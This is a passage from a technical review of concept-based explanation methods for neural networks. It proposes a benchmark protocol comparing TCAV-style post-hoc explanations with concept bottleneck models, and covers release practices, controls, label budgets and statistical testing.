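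The expected Sudoku results show how much a single-seed check can depend on a few boards. The black box answers on 4% of boards and gets 87.5% of those right. If the test set has 200 boards, as in the paper, that is seven correct answers out of eight, and one more error would lower this accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

Interpreto is a Python library for post-hoc explanation of trained language models, either through the words that influenced a prediction or through concepts in the model's activations. Comparing post-hoc and explainable-by-design methods would probably require combining Interpreto or a similar tool with PyC and checking that both tools process the inputs identically.

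### What to release with a result

A rerun needs more than code. The following items cover the gaps that caused trouble in the studies above.

- Data splits, as lists of file names or identifiers. Midavaine and colleagues published their splits for MetaShift and two other datasets, in the repository *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They withheld the user-study data because of European privacy law but released the analysis notebook, which is a reasonable fallback.
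- The final concept list, word for word, along with any candidates that a filter removed.
- Every prompt in full, with the sampling settings. Debole and colleagues' prompts included the image's class, which readers need to know before they interpret the concept labels.
- The label files that the model trained on, whether people or a model produced them. For generated labels, the raw scores are more useful than the thresholded values.
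- Seeds and all other settings. One command in the replication's repository trains CUB's CAVs at five strengths of regularisation, and the example CBM uses just one of the five sets. "CAVs from 100 images" doesn't identify which.
- Exact versions of the software, the backbone and any outside model, plus the trained weights. "CLIP" can refer to many different networks, and the same seed can give different results under another version of a library.
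- Predictions for every test example, including concept scores before rounding. For CUB's 5,794 test photos and 112 concepts, that is about 650,000 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. With this file, a reader could compute a metric that the paper left out, compare two models photo by photo, or find out whether a column of implausibly low AUCs contains a different measure.

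## A protocol for comparing the two families on equal terms

A single test can't treat the two families equally, because TCAV explains an existing network while a CBM replaces it. This protocol therefore has two tracks with separate results. It is a proposal based on the findings above and on general work on benchmarks, not an accepted standard.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain language models, is a precedent for separate tracks. It has two tracks, each with its own leaderboard. One compares ways of finding the parts of a network that matter for a task, and the other compares ways of finding concepts in the network's activations.

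The organisers should write the specification before anyone runs a method. It should cover the parts of an AI benchmark set out in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025): infrastructure, dataset, task, metrics, constraints and results.

### Track 1: explain a given network

1. The organisers publish a trained network, and every entrant explains that network. They choose a task the network does well. Mueller and colleagues follow this rule because a network that fails a task has little successful behaviour to explain. In their tests, GPT-2 Small got 92% of answers right on one language task and 6% on simple multiple-choice questions.

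2. The organisers score explanations against the network's behaviour, not against the rule that generated the data. As Agarwal, Ley and colleagues explain in *OpenXAI* (2022), a network can be accurate by using features that are only correlated with those in the rule, and an explanation that names them is then correct.

3. Every entrant predicts the effect of the same edits. The organisers prepare pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as CEBaB's reviews or redrawn robots, and run the network on both. Entrants see only the original input and the name of the change, and predict how the class scores will move. TCAV predicts only a direction, so the results need a column for getting the direction right as well as one for the size of the error.

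4. The organisers fix the edits in advance and keep some of them private. Mueller and colleagues do both, and for one task their private test set uses names and objects that never appear in the public data. An image benchmark could hold back whole species or foot shapes.

5. A by-design model enters only as an imitation of the given network. The entrant trains it on the network's outputs instead of the true labels, and predicts the effect of an edit by overwriting a concept in the bottleneck.

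The fifth rule requires a careful measure of agreement. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* trained a CBM partly to match the class scores of a linear classifier on the same backbone. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the CBM reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 82.3% without this training and 91.3% for the classifier it imitated. These figures measure agreement with the true labels, not with the classifier. Overall agreement with the given network would not be enough either, because a model that always gave the true label would agree with an 80%-accurate network on 80% of images without containing any information about that network. Track 1 should therefore report agreement separately for the images that the given network gets wrong.

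The track should also test explanations of several sizes. Mueller and colleagues let $f(k)$ be the fraction of the network's behaviour that remains when only a share $k$ of its connections stays intact, and they summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR and CMD differ when a network contains parts that hurt its performance. Leaving those parts out might raise $f$ to 1.3, which improves the CPR score but counts as an error of 0.3 in CMD. CMD is better for concept explanations, because a faithful explanation has to include the concepts that worsen the network's predictions. In a concept benchmark, $k$ could be the share of the concept list that the explanation uses.

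The protocol should also limit how flexible the search method can be. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, entries with non-linear components were substantially better at locating concepts. But a flexible enough search can construct a concept that the network doesn't represent in any usable form, so the results should list linear and non-linear entries separately.

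### Track 2: build a model from the same ingredients

In the second track, entrants may submit any model that predicts the label, gives a value for every listed concept and accepts corrections. A CBM, a concept embedding model and a post-hoc CBM all qualify. So does an ordinary network with linear probes, if the entrant adds the editing procedure of Laguna and colleagues. The organisers judge entries on task accuracy, concept quality and response to interventions, and they keep the following conditions the same for every entry.

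**Pretraining.** Every entry starts from the same backbone weights. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replacing a ResNet-50 with the newer Perception Encoder backbone raised CBM accuracy on ImageNet100 by 6 to 8 points, while changing the vision-language model that scored the concepts changed it by only 3 to 5 points. The same paper compares its best combination for each dataset with the published results of older methods, for example 92.5% against 65.1% for the label-free CBM on CIFAR-100, so readers can't tell how much of that 27-point gap comes from the method.

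One way to enforce this rule is to compute the backbone's features once and give them to every method, as *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* does. But this removes an advantage of by-design methods, which can use concept labels to train the whole network. The track therefore needs a frozen division and a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned division should include an ordinary network that learns the concepts as a side task, so that both families can use concept labels to shape their features.

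**Images and concept labels.** Every entry gets the same training images and task labels, and the same number of concept labels, including any used for validation. If only 100 images have concept labels, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is still allowed to learn the task from the remaining images by omitting the concept term from its loss for those images. Otherwise, the CBM would have only 100 images to train on, while other methods could use the full set.

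The organisers fix the concept list before training, because its length affects accuracy. In the post-hoc CBM of Gong and colleagues, adding concepts kept improving accuracy until the gains nearly levelled off at 300 concepts. A method that discovers its own concepts has to match them to the list, and a concept without a match counts as a failure.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a way to screen a concept list beforehand, using the entropy of a vision-language model's scores over the 100 best-matching concepts. Lower entropy means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is $\ln 100 = 4.61$. On ImageNet100, entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, it was 4.31 for the human-written attributes and 4.49 for terms from Roman law, so the screen can reject an absurd list but probably can't choose between two sensible ones.

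Each entry should run with both a linear label predictor and a small neural network. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* uses a linear predictor for its CBM and a small neural network for its concept embedding model. This is common practice, but some of the difference in accuracy between the two models may come from the extra layer.

**Tuning effort.** Every entry, including the controls, gets the same number of hyperparameter settings to try, for example 20, and the same rule for choosing among them. Conceptarium, which the PyTorch Concepts *User Guide* covers, uses configuration files that could make this easy to check for by-design models.

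**Test settings.** The organisers also fix the settings of each metric, because a single choice can change the ranking of methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) show this in *Quantus*, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, by changing the value that replaces hidden pixels in a faithfulness test. For interventions, Skirzyński and colleagues used the same selection rule and correction limits for all four of their architectures.

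### How to charge for labels from a vision-language model

A label-free CBM still uses supervision, because its concept labels come from a model trained on a huge number of captioned images. A fair benchmark would count these labels as some supervision, but less than the same number of human labels, because they are often wrong.

The proposed charge is the number of human labels that would have been equally useful. The organisers measure it with a reference method, a linear probe for each concept on the frozen backbone:

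$$B = n_{human} + n_{eq}$$

Here $n_{human}$ counts the human labels the entrant used, including any used to choose prompts. To find $n_{eq}$, the organisers train the probe on the machine-made labels, test it on human labels, and look up how many human training labels give the same concept AUC.

Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 5,000 training images and 20 concepts, which gives 100,000 possible concept labels. With human labels, the probe reaches an AUC of 0.82 from 2,000 labels, 0.85 from 10,000 and 0.87 from all 100,000. With machine-made labels on every image, it reaches 0.85, so $n_{eq}$ is 10,000. If the method also used 1,000 human labels to choose prompts, its total is 11,000, and it should be compared with a CBM trained on 11,000 human labels.

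The organisers should also calculate the charge for each concept, because an average can hide a concept that the vision-language model gets badly wrong. They should publish $n_{human}$ on its own too, because a company choosing a method cares about the 1,000 labels it must pay for. $B$ is for researchers who want to know which design makes better use of the same information.

Two more rules prevent hidden advantages. The prompts must not mention the image's class, and a method that is allowed to use the vision-language model must be compared with a black-box baseline that is also allowed to use it.

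### Controls

Each control below gets the same data, backbone and tuning as the entries.

| Control | How to build it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | Train from image to label without concepts | Attributing to the concepts an accuracy that the backbone reaches anyway |
| Random concepts | Replace the named concepts with the same number of meaningless ones | Attributing accuracy to the concepts' meaning when any list of that length would do |
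| Label predictor on true concepts | Train and test it on the dataset's own concept labels | Blaming a method for information that the concept list lacks |
| Hard CBM | Learn the concepts separately from the task and round them to 0 or 1 | Attributing to the concepts information that sits in the decimals |
| Simple linear probe | Fit one linear classifier per concept on the frozen backbone | Attributing good concept predictions to a complicated method when the backbone already supplies them |

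The random control has to use the same kind of concept layer as the entry. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, a CBM with a linear concept layer was about as accurate with random strings as with relevant concepts, at over 85% on ImageNet100. With a non-linear concept layer, using the irrelevant list lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Poor accuracy from a random control in one design is therefore not evidence that the control would also do poorly in another.

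The hard CBM also has a limit, since a list of zeros and ones can still identify the species on CUB's voted labels.

None of these controls directly shows whether information bypasses the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone, then comparing its accuracy with the model's own. The table shows their results for CUB's image-level labels.

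| Model | Model's own accuracy | From concept scores | From concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | not applicable |
| Concept embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |

About 15 points of the concept embedding model's accuracy depend on information that users can't see in its concept scores. The vectors may compensate for missing concepts, so this isn't necessarily a defect. But a table with only task accuracy would put this model 9 points ahead of the CBM, even though its concept scores carry less information about the species than the CBM's do.

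### Why the result should be a profile

OpenXAI and Quantus both report several kinds of score. In the Quantus paper, Hedström and colleagues sort their metrics into six groups, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and say that no single metric suits every task. In the OpenXAI paper, Agarwal and colleagues compared six methods that rate the importance of each input feature, along with a random baseline, and their results show details that a single total score would hide.

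For logistic regression models, the explanation methods SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both had perfect or nearly perfect agreement with the correct explanation. But on synthetic data, SmoothGrad's instability under small changes to the input was 9.7 on a log scale, close to the random baseline's 11.6, while Integrated Gradients had an instability of 1.2. Averaging many faithfulness metrics with a few stability metrics would make the two methods look similar.

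The near-perfect agreement is also unsurprising, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its weights, so a gradient-based method almost has to recover them. Reporting a profile of scores lets readers discount a column like this one, which a total would include in the ranking.

For Track 2, the profile should include task accuracy, concept AUC, accuracy after each number of corrections, leakage alongside completeness, the label charge, and a test of whether concept scores respond to the image. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept describes, the concept embedding model's scores fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The blurring still changed the model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

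A total would also reward the wrong kind of improvement. Von Laszewski and colleagues warn that vendors may optimise hardware for a benchmark and neglect problems it doesn't cover. Similarly, a developer could raise a concept model's total by reducing leakage, even if the model hardly uses its concepts. Profiles still allow some rankings. A model that is at least as good as another in every column and better in some ranks higher whatever weights the reader prefers.

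### Seeds, pairs and intervals

Each entry should run with at least five seeds. A given seed should fix the same data split and the same concept-labelled images for every method, so that researchers can compare methods within each seed. The accuracies below are invented.

| Seed | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 72% | 2 |
| 2 | 70% | 69% | 1 |
| 3 | 76% | 73% | 3 |
| 4 | 71% | 71% | 0 |
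| 5 | 79% | 75% | 4 |

The mean difference is 2 points and the standard deviation of the differences is 1.58. With five seeds, the 95% interval is

$$2 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{1.58}{\sqrt{5}} = 2 \pm 1.96$$

or about 0.04 to 3.96 points. Treating the ten runs as unrelated would give an interval from about -2.4 to 6.4. Pairing helps here because both models do well on the same seeds, which is likely when a seed determines the data. If it only sets the starting weights, two different architectures have little in common and pairing may not help.

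The result is still fragile. If Model A had been one point worse on seed 4, the interval would have run from about -0.6 to 4.2 and included zero. Ten seeds are better. Skirzyński and colleagues also used a paired t-test to compare their models within seeds.

Running a model with several seeds doesn't show how much its results depend on which photos are in a fixed test set. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the test photos. The standard error of their accuracy gap is then about 0.4 points with CUB's 5,794 test photos, and 1.6 points with 400, which is roughly a fifth of Derm7pt. A small medical dataset can therefore leave a 2-point gap uncertain however many seeds the researchers run.

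A profile also creates many chances for a false positive. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. The organisers should name one main measure per track in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons, for example with Holm's method. For 20 comparisons, this method checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/20, the next against 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Schmalwasser and colleagues used this kind of correction when they tested whether labelling errors were correlated with a network's activations.

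### A ranking that flips

The invented dataset from the section on charging also shows why label budgets matter. Suppose one paper trains a CBM on all 100,000 human concept labels, and another builds a post-hoc CBM using 2,000 of them. The post-hoc CBM's concept scores are those of the linear probe.

| Comparison | CBM, concept AUC | Post-hoc CBM, concept AUC | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (100,000 labels against 2,000) | 0.91 | 0.82 | CBM |
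| 2,000 labels each | 0.74 | 0.82 | Post-hoc CBM |
| 10,000 labels each | 0.84 | 0.85 | Post-hoc CBM, narrowly |
| 100,000 labels each | 0.91 | 0.87 | CBM |

In the published figures, the CBM leads the probe by 9 points. With 2,000 labels each, the CBM trails by 8 points because that is too few labels to train a whole network to recognise the concepts, while the probe fits only one direction per concept. With 100,000 labels each, the CBM leads again, but by only 4 points.

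The numbers are invented, but Laguna and colleagues saw a similar pattern in how models responded to interventions when they reduced the number of concept labels. The organisers should therefore run Track 2 at several label budgets and publish the results at each one. In this example, a clinic that can afford to label 100 scans should choose the post-hoc CBM, and one that already has labels for all 5,000 should choose the CBM.
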